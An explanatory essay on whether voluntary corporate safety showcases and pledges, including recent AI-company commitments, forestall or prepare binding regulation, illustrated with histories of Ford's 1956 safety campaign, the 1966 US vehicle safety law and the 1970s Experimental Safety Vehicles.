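# Voluntary safety demonstrations as a substitute for binding AI regulation

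## What a safety showcase is, and how it could take the place of a rule

When a government considers a new safety rule, the companies that would have to obey it often offer a voluntary demonstration or commitment first. For example, a carmaker might build a safe prototype, an electricity board might stage a public crash test, or an AI developer might publish its test results or sign a pledge. Legislators can then drop the bill, delay it to see how the companies do, copy the companies' offer into it, or pass it unchanged. If they legislate too early, they may fix the wrong requirement in law for years, but if they delay the bill, it may never come back.

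Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, is in roughly this position. His bill would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A voluntary alternative now exists. On September 29, 2026, six large technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits that creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that much of AI policy worldwide consists of voluntary actions that governments recommend and companies take.

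### Terms

A *safety showcase* is a prototype, public test, demonstration fleet or published test report that a company uses to show that its technology can be made safe. A *voluntary commitment*, or pledge, is a public promise about safety that no law requires and no regulator can directly enforce. Companies often present the two together, but a pledge states what a company will do and, unlike a showcase, is not evidence about its technology.

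*Self-regulation* is broader, and means that an industry sets and polices its own safety standards. In the AI version that *Beyond Training* (2026) describes, the participating companies write the standards, no independent body certifies the results, and reputation, contracts and pressure between the parties replace government enforcement.

A *binding rule* is a legal requirement with a penalty for breaking it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses penalties a regulator might use on AI developers, from public naming and fines to the loss of a licence. Pledges and rules overlap slightly. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise. The company could still openly withdraw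 the promise, which it cannot do with a law.

*Forestalling* means preventing, weakening or delaying a binding rule by acting voluntarily first. Economists often call this "preemption", which is easily confused with *federal preemption*, where a national law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. If Utah's legislators decide not to pursue a bill because of a voluntary accord, the accord has forestalled the bill. If Utah passes the bill and Congress then voids it, that is federal preemption, whether or not the companies offered anything. Both are current issues in American AI politics. The main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year have been an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

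### What a demonstration proves

On July 17, 1984, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a driverless train into a flask, a heavy steel container it used to move spent nuclear fuel by rail. The locomotive weighed 140 tonnes and the flask 48, and the planned speed was 90 to 100 miles per hour. The Board wanted to demonstrate its confidence in the transport of spent fuel, according to *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), the papers it gave its guests. The flask held, losing 0.29 of its 100 pounds per square inch of pressure (ANS Nuclear Cafe, *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test*, 2020). The Board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said on camera that nothing would convince people who still doubted after this, in a statement quoted in Collins and Pinch's *Crash!* (2002).

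The crash proved that one flask, struck in one position by one train, stayed shut. That refutes the claim that no flask could survive such a collision, but the Board's own papers show the limits of the evidence. The flask held steel bars instead of fuel. The crash tested only impact, whereas the international regulations that already governed flasks also covered a 30-minute fire at 800 °C and eight hours under 15 metres of water. The crash was also easier to withstand than the regulations' own impact test, a nine-metre drop onto an unyielding surface, which is less dramatic to watch. The Board's engineers had calculated beforehand that the crash would exert about half the peak force of that drop.

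Even a test that a regulator designs does not fully match real conditions. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will certify a new jet engine, the maker must fire dead birds into it while it runs at full power: one four-pound bird, a volley of eight smaller ones, and a volley of sixteen even smaller ones. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) collects the disputes about what a pass means. The birds travel at 200 knots, though aircraft at low altitude may fly at 250. The test uses chickens in place of gulls and ducks, real flocks can number in the hundreds, and critics doubt that "manicured test-engines" represent engines in service. The FAA defends its choices, and Downer thinks both sides of the dispute over speed end up relying on assumptions that nobody can test. He concludes that engineers cannot claim to know a complex machine until they have long experience with it.

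The gap is usually wider with a showcase, because the company picks the conditions. A legislator who has watched a successful one still does not know whether every product will perform like the one on display. Engineers may have built the prototype by hand, and nothing obliges the company to sell anything like it. The legislator also does not know what the safety feature would cost per unit in ordinary production, and arguments over a rule are often about that cost. Someone also has to check the company's claims. For AI developers' commitments, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that the companies define what safety means, evaluate whether they have met their own standards, and interpret the results.

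### Three readings of a voluntary offer

Seven AI companies made safety pledges to the White House in July 2023. Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it remained to be seen whether these would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Most voluntary offers can be read either way, or as having little to do with regulation.

On the *substitute* reading, the offer takes the place of the rule. Industry has sometimes stated this aim openly. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, quote the technical director of the American appliance makers' association, who thought the only way to avoid government regulation was "to move faster than the government". They then model the idea using pollution. Total pollution control, Z, is the sum of a voluntary part, Zv, and a mandatory part, Zm. Firms choose Zv first. Citizens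 observe it and decide whether to bear the cost of organising and lobbying. If they do, both sides spend money on influence, and the outcome determines Zm. Finally, the firms produce and sell.

In this model, an offer prevents a law when it leaves citizens with too little to gain from a political fight to make the fight worthwhile. Firms therefore make offers only when organising is moderately hard for citizens. An offer would waste money if organising were so hard that citizens would stay out anyway, and keeping them out may cost firms more than it is worth if organising is very easy.

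The same model also gives the best case for accepting an offer. Under a condition on how the two sides' lobbying interacts, each extra unit of voluntary control (Zv) lowers mandatory control (Zm) by less than one unit, so a fight after the offer would end in more total control than a fight without it. If citizens still decline to fight, they must be better off. The firms are better off too, or they would not have made the offer. But the model assumes that voluntary control is binding, for example because the firm has built it into its plant. A pledge that a company can revoke does not meet that assumption, and a prototype that nobody can buy provides no control. Griffin (2023) made a similar complaint about the 2023 AI pledges in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, writing that without penalties or a watchdog they amounted to a handshake. *Private Politics and Public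 Regulation*, which presents a later model in the *Review of Economic Studies*, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

On the *rehearsal* reading, the voluntary offer prepares the way for a binding rule. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (February 2025), Wildeford argues that legislators are bad at predicting which requirements will work. Companies can try out practices at their own risk, and the ones that work spread through the industry. The law then makes those practices compulsory for the firms that held out, perhaps with additions. His example is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations and the FAA later based its regulations on them.

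Wildeford gives no source for that history, and it is probably too simple. Congress put pilots and aircraft under federal licensing in 1926, when passenger airlines barely existed, so company practice and law developed together. Anderljung and colleagues, who also say that self-regulation often serves as the foundation for other regulation, offer stronger examples. Since the 1980s, European product-safety law has relied on technical standards to specify its requirements in detail, and members of the World Trade Organization have committed to use international standards in domestic regulation as far as possible. These cases show that law can draw on expertise from outside government, but not that a voluntary scheme leads to a law that nobody had yet decided to pass. Anderljung and colleagues also expect self-regulation alone to be insufficient for the most capable AI models.

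Voluntary practice can also become a legal standard without legislation. Wildeford notes that when courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do, so skipping a precaution that most of the industry has adopted can count against a company. A company may also show, without meaning to, that a rule is workable. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, call self-regulation a double-edged sword because it may head off legislation, but if it doesn't, regulators may demand more of the firms that have shown what they can do. A successful showcase likewise makes it harder for a company to argue later that the precaution it demonstrated is impossible.

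Wildeford doubts that safety practices will become law quickly enough for AI. Aviation had decades to make that transition. In the meantime, competition also leads companies to back out of their promises. Google, for example, said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons, but dropped that commitment in 2025.

On the *unconnected* reading, companies and legislators each act for their own reasons. Firms want to look good to customers and staff, the common explanation for corporate good works, though Malhotra (2019) cites evidence that consumers care more about price. Laws also have other causes. Wildeford recalls that the collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911, which killed 78 people, led directly to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that the Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and that more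 than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the election may explain it better than anything the companies have demonstrated or signed.

### Four questions

Four questions help tell these readings apart in an episode. Did the company make the offer when a rule was near? Did the offer add anything to what the company already did or the law already required? Did the company or its allies use the offer to argue against the rule? Did the company scale back the offer when the threat of a rule passed?

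| Question | If the offer substitutes | If it rehearses | If it is unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a rule near? | Yes | Often | Only by coincidence |
| Did it add anything? | Enough to satisfy the audience | Yes, in a form that a rule can copy | Whatever the market rewards |
| Did anyone use it against the rule? | Yes | No, or only to ask for a different rule | No |
| Did it shrink afterwards? | Yes | No, or a rule took it over | Only for other reasons, such as poor sales |

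The third and fourth questions are the most useful for telling the readings apart. An offer timed close to a rule fits two of the readings, and an offer that adds something real fits all of them, because firms in Maxwell and colleagues' model forestall the law by actually cutting pollution. The second question mainly settles whether the public got anything in exchange.

The answers are in dated records, such as dockets, product lists, testimony and budgets, so none of this requires a view of anyone's motive. That helps, because a large company seldom has a single motive. The engineers who build a safe prototype may believe in it completely while the company's lobbyists cite it as a reason to wait, and the engineers' sincerity does not make the rule arrive any sooner.

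### The missing comparison

The central difficulty is that nobody observes what the law would have been without the offer. Counting cases does not solve this, because companies mostly make offers when they already face the threat of a rule. Suppose that 100 bills have strong public support and 100 have weak support, and that companies make offers only against the strong ones. Without offers, 60 of the strong bills would have passed, but with offers 40 do, while 5 of the weak bills pass. The offers prevented 20 laws, yet they appear to make laws more likely, because 40 of the 100 bills that drew offers passed and only 5 of the other 100 did. In a single case, an offer can also appear to have stopped a bill that would have died in committee anyway.

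Experiments get around part of the problem by controlling who hears about an offer. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked voters, activists and government officials about strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. They varied what the programme promised, such as 30 or 70 percent recycled content, and whether half or all of the companies joined. In simulations that Malhotra reports, the side in favour of regulation dominated in 68 percent of cases with no voluntary programme. When every company joined, this fell to 16 percent for a weak programme and 4 percent for a demanding one. Most of the effect therefore came from full participation rather than from how demanding the programme was.

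That is the best direct evidence that voluntary action can substitute for rules, but it measures public support for rules, not the passage of laws, which also depends on committee chairs, lobbying money and courts. The evidence on public opinion is also mixed. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested the opposite possibility, that people see a company's action as a sign that a problem is serious enough to need a law. In their two studies, announced changes in corporate practice could increase support for legislation, though the effects depended on the respondent's politics.

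Field data mostly cover the earlier step, in which the threat of regulation leads firms to offer voluntary action. Maxwell and colleagues found that American releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, which no rule then limited, fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, and the study uses this membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. This suggests that a threat brings voluntary action, but the data do not show whether that action then stopped any law.

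To show that a voluntary offer took the place of a rule, a historian has to rely on decisions that tie the two together. In the air-bag demonstration programme of the 1970s, for example, American carmakers promised fleets of cars with air bags, and the government held back a mandate. Even in such a case, the official in charge may have wanted to hold back the rule anyway and found the offer convenient.

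## Carmakers, the first safety cars and the 1966 law, 1949 to 1966

For the first half of the twentieth century, most Americans who worked on road safety blamed drivers for crashes. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of air bags by a former insurance executive, reports that police forces, driving teachers and safety associations, led by the National Safety Council, held drivers responsible for almost every accident and thought cars were as safe as their makers could build them. They relied on the "three E's" of enforcement, education and road engineering. In their defence, Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'* points out that deaths per mile driven fell by 80 percent between the early 1920s and the late 1950s. But Americans were driving so much more that 34,000 to 39,000 people still died each year in the 1950s.

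Carmakers also believed that safety did not sell, and they cited Nash Motors as evidence. In 1949 Nash put seat belts in 40,000 cars, and a year later it found that owners had used only 1,000 of them. The lawyer Ralph Nader later disputed the example, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), a history of the federal role in road safety. He argued that the belt was meant to steady a passenger asleep in a reclining seat, and that Nash hid it under the seat, left it out of the owner's manual and never advertised it as crash protection. If he was right, the Nash figures are almost no evidence of whether drivers wanted protection in a crash.

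### The second collision

Hugh DeHaven, a researcher at Cornell University's medical school, had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to know why. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls from 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the body can briefly withstand 200 times the force of gravity, so a structure that spreads the force of a crash can prevent many injuries. He called this idea "packaging" when he applied it to cars. In 1952 he told automotive engineers that Americans drove their families around like people "shipping fragile valuable objects loose inside a container".

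The road data came from Indiana, where a state police sergeant, Elmer Paul, had officers record how people died in crashes they might have survived. In 1953 Cornell extended the method to all injuries and to parts of Maryland and North Carolina. For sixty days, patrolmen and doctors filled in detailed forms on every wreck in the sample areas. The results, published in December 1954, contradicted the popular belief that it was lucky to be "thrown clear". About a fifth of the victims were injured because they were outside the car, and ejection more than doubled the risk of a serious injury. Cornell suggested stronger door latches and seat belts.

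In a crash, the car hits something, and then the occupant hits the car or the road. Safety researchers later called the occupant's impact the *second collision*. The manufacturer can make it milder, whoever is to blame for the first. The car's design was therefore a cause of injury in its own right, and so a possible subject for a law.

Doctors took up the idea first. In 1954 and early 1955, the American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Surgeons asked carmakers to act voluntarily. By the end of 1955, the AMA's delegates wanted the president to seek a law creating a national body to approve and regulate car construction.

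### Ford's Lifeguard campaign

Ford began selling safety features based on the research in September 1955. The fullest account is Ronan's *Seat Belts* (1979), a history that the US Department of Transportation commissioned. Ford's engineers had studied crash injuries since 1951. They had also compared 81 cars with belts and 81 without, matched by make, weight, accident type and impact speed, and found about 60 percent less injury with belts.

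Every 1956 Ford had door latches designed to stay shut in a crash, a plastic-backed mirror, and a steering wheel with its hub six inches below the rim, so that the wheel gave way gradually under the driver's chest. Seat belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors were optional. Ford called the package "Lifeguard Design". Ronan gives retail prices of $25 for belts and padding together and $16 for padding alone, but elsewhere he puts a pair of front belts at about $30 installed. Ford decided against making belts standard because of the cost. At $5 a belt, five belts in each of 1.5 million cars would have cost $37.5 million, for a device that most customers knew little about.

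Robert McNamara, the vice-president who ran the Ford Division, ordered a large publicity campaign. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent to about $21.8 million and set aside a third of that for safety. Cornell's John Moore, who had succeeded DeHaven as head of the crash project, introduced the new models in a television special. Dealers received brochures that compared pictures of crashed Fords and Chevrolets. On live television, a crane lifted a car off the ground by a seat belt.

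The crane test showed that the belt could bear the weight of a car in a steady pull, but not what a belt does to a human body in a sudden stop, which was what critics of belts were concerned about. Ford's comparison of 81 matched pairs was far better evidence on that question, but it would not have worked well on television.

A month after the launch, almost 60 percent of car owners in a national survey understood what the package was for and associated it with Ford. At the Chicago Automobile Show, 31 percent of those who said they would like to buy a Ford gave safety as their main reason. Among people who bought a 1956 Ford, the figure was 14 percent, according to a questionnaire that McNamara released in 1957.

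Orders are better evidence of demand than surveys. Ford announced in November 1956 that one buyer in seven had ordered seat belts and 45 percent had ordered padding. Ronan also gives a lower figure for belts, 11.2 percent. Either figure is high for a new accessory. In the first year each was offered, 4 percent of buyers ordered power steering and 6 percent ordered tinted glass. McNamara told Congress that Ford had suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month, and that dealers had run short.

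By then Ford's safety campaign was over. Chevrolet, Ford's main rival, pulled ahead in late December 1955. In late January Ford's top management told the publicity department to play down safety in favour of styling and performance, and new advertisements followed in March. By late summer Ford's advertising no longer mentioned safety. Ford kept the safety equipment on its cars but added no new safety features to the 1957 models.

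### Did safety fail to sell?

Ford executives pointed to falling sales, and the industry concluded that safety did not sell. A common version of the joke was that "McNamara sold safety and Chevrolet sold cars". The sales figures do not support this conclusion. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, but the industry's fell by 26.6 percent. The Ford company's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 percent, while the share of General Motors (GM), Chevrolet's parent, stayed at 50.8 percent. Chevrolet had also restyled its cars that year, while Ford had hardly changed its own.

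Some Ford officials went further and credited the campaign with selling about 200,000 more cars than expected. They were defending their own project, and no figures show what Ford would have sold without the campaign. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that promoting safety ruined Ford's year, but it doesn't establish that the campaign increased sales.

Even by Ford's own figure, six in seven buyers did not get belts. Ronan estimates that across the industry, no more than 5 to 7 percent of buyers of 1956 models bought them. Safety features sold well as accessories, but most people on the road remained unprotected. Belts became widespread only after states began to require them. In 1961, following a New York law, the major carmakers announced that all their 1962 models would have anchorages for lap belts, and they made front belts standard from January 1964. Howard Pyle, the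 head of the National Safety Council, who did not favor federal regulation, told the Senate in 1966 that state laws were the main reason carmakers had adopted belts.

For the same reason, Ronan's estimate of the deaths caused by Ford's retreat is too high. He multiplies Ford's own forecast, that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 lives a year, by a ten-year delay to get 200,000 unnecessary deaths. This assumes that everyone would have bought belts at once and worn them. The features that came as standard are a more reliable measure of what the campaign achieved. Cornell's later studies of accidents involving 1956 Fords found up to 60 percent fewer door openings, and half as many chest injuries with the new steering wheel.

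### General Motors and the missing belt standard

GM held that safety meant preventing accidents, and that this was a job for driving teachers, police and road builders. Its engineering vice-president, Charles Chayne, said that seat belts could themselves cause serious injury. Its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, told a reporter that GM was "just waiting to find out if they are any good".

Gandelot also chaired the seat-belt committee of the carmakers' trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. The committee's 1955 report concluded that engineers could not ethically recommend belts until someone had established whether belts helped or harmed people in major collisions. Its evidence included a study in which Ohio State University researchers dropped drugged dogs in a cage, held by window-washers' belts across their stomachs. Ford and Chrysler rejected the findings, and the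 association never released the report.

GM may also have helped end Ford's campaign. Nader wrote that a GM executive called Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object, and that others appealed to former GM men in Ford's management, arguing that talk of crashes hurt everyone's sales. Ronan repeats the story but relies almost entirely on Nader, and Ford's position in the sales race could by itself explain the decision. Albaum is less critical of GM, saying it reacted cautiously to the research on belts and helped Cornell design its crash reports.

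Customers could not tell a strong seat belt from a weak one by looking at it, and new manufacturers were entering the business quickly. In November 1954 the American Standards Association, a private body that wrote industrial standards, met belt makers, insurers and carmakers to begin work on a common standard. The carmakers' association called the project premature and said it would duplicate work by the Society of Automotive Engineers that was not expected to be finished until the late 1950s. The standards body then dropped the project for lack of a consensus. The engineers published recommendations sooner than expected, in November 1955, but no one had to follow them.

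Early in 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, bought 39 brands of seat belt and tested them using methods devised by the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Two-thirds failed. Buckles broke, stitching tore and floor brackets ruptured. The failures included belts offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs, both made by GM, which had begun offering belts in late 1955 under pressure from competitors. GM therefore had some reason to worry about the quality of belts, but the trade association it dominated had opposed the obvious remedy of government minimum standards. In 1963 Congress passed a law ordering the Commerce Department to set such standards, according to Rothberg (1976), in *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program*.

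### Safety cars from outside the industry

Unlike Ford, which had cars to sell, others built safety showcases to put pressure on carmakers. Liberty Mutual, an insurance company that had helped start Cornell's road research in 1951, paid for a car that applied the findings. *1957 Cornell-Liberty Safety Car* (2016), by The Henry Ford, the museum that now owns the car, describes a rebuilt 1956 Ford Fairlane with more than 60 protective features. The driver sat in the middle and steered with two handles instead of a wheel. The folding doors latched in three places, the bumper went all the way round, and five wipers cleaned a panoramic windscreen. Cornell and Liberty Mutual wanted the public and, above all, carmakers to pay attention to crash protection, and did not plan to sell such a car.

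A second version followed in 1961. Nader put the cost of the ten-year project at $250,000 and called it a "stinging rebuke" to an industry that had left the job to an insurer. The cars made it harder to claim that nobody knew how to build a safer interior, but they did not show what the features would cost in mass production or whether anyone would buy a car with handles for steering. Manufacturers ignored or ridiculed the cars, according to Albaum, and insurers stopped designing cars for the next decade. Nader reported that an experimental 1963 Ford Mustang had eight of the safety features, but that Ford dropped them all before production.

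New York State also commissioned a feasibility study for its own safe car. William Stieglitz, an engineer who had worked on the study, testified to Congress in 1966 that safety standards should state the result a car must achieve and leave the design to its maker, a principle that Congress included in the law.

### What the industry offered Congress

Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama congressman, held the first hearings on car safety in 1956 and spent years on a modest bill to require safety equipment only on cars that the federal government bought. The House passed it in 1959 and in each of the next two Congresses. The trade association testified that the bill was unnecessary because "nationally recognized performance standards already are available", meaning voluntary ones that its associates had written. Roberts finally got the bill out of a Senate committee by trading his support for a bill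 on medical care for commercial fishermen, and it became law in August 1964. Nader blamed the industry for the delay in the Senate.

The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, then listed 17 requirements for the 1967 models it would buy. They included padded dashboards, safety door latches, impact-absorbing steering wheels and seat belt anchorages. These were close to what Ford had sold in 1956. Nader complained that the agency had let company engineers comment on the drafts until they went to the printer, and had merely approved safety options that already existed.

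Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened broader hearings in March 1965. That April the carworkers' union offered to support the industry's campaign for a cut in the car tax if the companies spent some of the benefit on safety devices. The companies refused. In July GM's chairman and president told Ribicoff's committee that GM had given $1 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for traffic safety research and would meet most of the government's purchasing requirements ahead of schedule. Senator Robert Kennedy then asked what GM spent on safety research. After some confusion, its president gave a figure of $1.25 million, which covered only outside research, and conceded that the company had made $1.7 billion in profit the year before. GM later put its total safety spending at $193 million, but the exchange had already hurt the company.

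The government encouraged the industry to think that voluntary action could prevent a law. In January 1966 Commerce Secretary John Connor, a former GM director, praised the carmakers in Detroit for committing $10 million to a safety institute at the University of Michigan. He told them that if the industry led responsibly, there would be "correspondingly less pressure for government action".

Less than six weeks later, on March 2, President Johnson asked Congress for a safety law. His bill was weak, allowing the government to set standards only if it found after two years that existing ones were inadequate. The industry offered instead to write voluntary standards itself, under an exemption from antitrust law and together with the Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission, which represented the states and had existed on paper since 1958 but had started work only in 1965. In April, Time reported,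 John Bugas, a Ford vice-president speaking for the manufacturers, proposed a board of four car-company presidents and an outside chairman to police the industry. He suggested that the companies would have shared safety information earlier if they had not feared antitrust prosecution.

The next day the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, read out a letter from the government's antitrust chief, Donald Turner. Turner wrote that antitrust law had not stopped companies from developing safety devices together. His department was investigating the carmakers for cooperating "to suppress, not to promote" devices that reduced exhaust pollution. The Justice Department also objected that the industry's plan to work through the states' commission would delay new safety devices and leave their timing largely to the manufacturers.

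In its report, the Senate committee gave a more general reason for refusing, which was that voluntary standards had largely failed and buyers could not judge the relative safety of competing cars. The committee could not tell whether safety really did not sell, which was the supposed lesson of Ford's campaign. But it observed that the industry believed so and had neglected safety engineering as a result, and this became an argument for regulation.

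### The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act

The industry at first wanted no bill, then accepted one that gave the government discretion, and finally asked for mandatory standards with a large role for the states' commission. The Senate passed the bill 76 to 0, and Johnson signed it on September 9, 1966.

The Act required the government to issue its first standards by January 31, 1967, and new and revised ones a year later. Congress expected the first set to draw on the 17 purchasing requirements. Each standard had to be practicable and to specify how a car must perform, such as how well its brakes must work, without dictating the design. Manufacturers had to tell owners about safety defects, and federal standards overrode inconsistent state ones. The Act also required the government to develop and test experimental vehicles, which led to the prototypes of the early 1970s.

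The carmakers did win some points. Both houses voted down criminal penalties, and the law capped fines at $1,000 per violation and $400,000 for a related series, which was about two hours of GM's profit at its 1964 rate.

### How much was Nader's doing?

Quillette argues that Nader was much less of a lone campaigner than in the familiar story, which gives him most of the credit. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked GM's Corvair, a small rear-engined car, came out in November 1965. Doctors had made the case for redesigning cars a decade earlier, and a Chicago lawyer, Harold Katz, had argued in 1956 that injured people could sue over unsafe designs. Nader had worked as a paid consultant at the Labor Department and helped to plan Ribicoff's hearings, which opened eight months before the book appeared. Federal tests later found that the Corvair handled at least as well as some other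 cars of its time.

Quillette argues that Congress acted mainly to punish GM, which had hired detectives to look for damaging information about Nader, and whose president had to apologise on television on March 22, 1966. The affair probably explains much of the law's severity, but not why there was a bill, because Johnson had sent his to Congress three weeks before the apology. Road deaths had risen from 38,000 in 1961 to about 49,000 in 1965, and in April 1965 a Gallup poll had already found 55 percent of Americans in favour of a law requiring seat belts in new cars.

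The revisionist case is weaker in claiming that the carmakers had already agreed to almost every interior change the doctors wanted before Ribicoff's hearings began. The final purchasing requirements came out only in June 1965, and in July senators were still pressing the companies to make the devices standard on all cars. Whatever the companies had agreed to, they were responding to a government requirement, as Quillette itself says.

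### The four questions

Federal regulation was not close in September 1955. The doctors' call for it and the first seat-belt bill in the Senate came after Ford's launch. McNamara did warn his colleagues that the government would soon step in if the industry did nothing, so the threat of regulation played some part in Ford's decision, as did his own belief in safety and the car's need for a selling point. In 1966, by contrast, carmakers made their offers in response to a bill already before Congress.

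Ford's package clearly went beyond the law, since every buyer got the latches and the steering wheel and no law required them, while the self-policing board offered only a promise. The clearest use of voluntary measures against a rule was the trade association's testimony that voluntary standards made Roberts's bill unnecessary. That testimony may have helped delay a small law for five years, though the record does not show why the Senate failed to act on it. Opponents of regulation used Ford's campaign mostly after it had ended, as supposed proof that customers did not care about safety.

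The campaign shrank within months, for commercial reasons, while the threat of a law was growing. That fits the unconnected reading best. The equipment later served as a rehearsal, because it was included in the government's purchasing requirements and, through them, in the first federal standards. The offers of 1966 were an attempt at substitution that came too late. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, an offer has to prevent opponents from organising, and the doctors, Ribicoff and Nader had already done so.

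Carmakers might have kept Congress from acting if they had offered safety features earlier and kept offering them. Ronan thinks competition over safety could have taken hold in 1956, and that Ford's retreat may have helped bring about federal regulation. Even then, with only one buyer in seven ordering belts, competition would probably have taken many years to protect most drivers.

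## The Experimental Safety Vehicles, 1970 to 1980

Under the 1966 Act, the US Department of Transportation wrote a crash-safety specification, signed contracts for prototypes to meet it, and hired an independent company to test them. The prototypes became known as Experimental Safety Vehicles (ESVs). The department decided what they would demonstrate, whereas Ford had decided for itself what its 1955 safety campaign would show the public.

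The programme began in 1968 with three contract studies on designing a car as a complete safety system. According to Rothberg, the Department wanted to show that much safer cars were feasible, interest the public in them, apply the results to new standards, and get carmakers to do more research of their own. In 1972 the transportation secretary, John Volpe, said a major aim was to turn the prototypes' safety features into requirements for mass-produced cars. His statement is in *Discussion: Rulemaking and the Experimental Safety Vehicle Program* (1972), the record of a session at that year's international ESV conference in Washington.

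### The specification

The Department wanted a family sedan in the 4,000-pound class. Its occupants had to survive a head-on crash into a solid obstacle at 50 mph and side impacts at up to 30 mph, according to *Developing the death-proof car* (Rolf, 2013). The car also had to meet requirements for braking, handling, visibility, fire prevention, emergency escape and pedestrian protection.

The 50 mph crash was far more severe than anything in the regulations. The government's planned standard for air bags used a barrier crash at 30 mph. Because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed, a car stopping from 50 mph has to lose about 2.8 times as much energy as one stopping from 30 mph, and it needs about 2.8 times the distance to keep the average force on the occupants the same. Designers could add that distance with a longer front end or a protruding bumper, but both made the car bigger.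 The potential benefit was large, however. Nader (1973) wrote in *The Car of Your Future* that about 90 percent of motorists' deaths happened in crashes no more severe than this one.

### The cars

The Department signed contracts with four American companies in 1970 and 1971. Two of them, the industrial manufacturer AMF and the aircraft maker Fairchild-Hiller, came from outside the car industry. They competed for a follow-up contract, which was to go to the company with the better car. General Motors (GM) and Ford had non-competitive contracts for one dollar each.

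All four cars had air bags. AMF gave its car a hydraulic front bumper that could travel 30 inches in a high-speed crash. Fairchild's bumper slid forward 12 inches whenever the car went faster than 30 mph, and pulled back in when the driver selected reverse or park. Ford modified a production model, with a frame that would crumple and absorb 65 percent of the energy of the 50 mph crash. GM's car was more than 18 feet long, and its rear air bags inflated from a padded "credenza" in front of the back seat. GM displayed the car among the Oldsmobiles at the 1972 Chicago Auto Show. The show's published history describes GM's one-dollar job as a public service.

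Foreign carmakers joined in at the US government's insistence. Twelve prototypes were displayed together at Transpo '72, a transport fair held outside the conference and visited by about a million people. Volkswagen had rejected air bags in favour of belts that an explosive charge tightened in a crash. Mercedes-Benz brought a 4,620-pound car with anti-lock brakes, which the specification did not require. Toyota's two-seater used microwaves to detect an approaching object so that its air bags could inflate just before impact. Fiat gave the figures most useful to a legislator. It estimated that the safety version of its smallest production car weighed 46 percent more than the ordinary car and would cost about 40 percent more.

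### Test results

The contracts assigned the official testing of the American cars to an independent company, Dynamic Science (Stahler, 1973, *ESV Test Methodology and Results*). It tested them in May and December 1972 and July 1973. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency in the Department that wrote car standards, considered the cars a moderate success. All four met or exceeded every safety standard NHTSA had issued or proposed by mid-1970, and they did best at protecting people in crashes.

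Those standards were easier than the ESV specification, so meeting them does not show that anyone would have survived at 50 mph. In *Experimental Safety Vehicle Crashworthiness Design* (Wingenbach and Schwarz, 1972), AMF's engineers concluded from analysis and from bumper tests at up to 50 mph that a car could meet or exceed the crash goals. But a working bumper is only part of the protection an occupant needs, and engineers did not agree on how to measure survival. Gunther Brenken, the head of the German carmakers' association, pointed out at the Washington conference that there was still no internationally accepted test dummy. John Edwards, who ran NHTSA's research, said that his staff were working on better dummies and that he wanted to crash cars with human volunteers inside.

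In June 1973, before testing was complete, the Department dismayed the contractors by announcing that it would build no more family sedans, because Americans were buying smaller cars. It had spent $14.6 million developing and testing the sedans.

### Did GM and Ford build cars to discredit the goal?

Nader wrote in 1973 that GM and Ford had disliked the programme from the start but could not stop it. He said they had therefore built heavy cars of 5,000 to 6,000 pounds, full of expensive metals, to convince the Department that safe cars were impractical. His earlier column, *A New Chance for Auto Safety*, makes the same charge and contrasts the two companies with the firms from outside the industry, whose cars had done well in crash tests.

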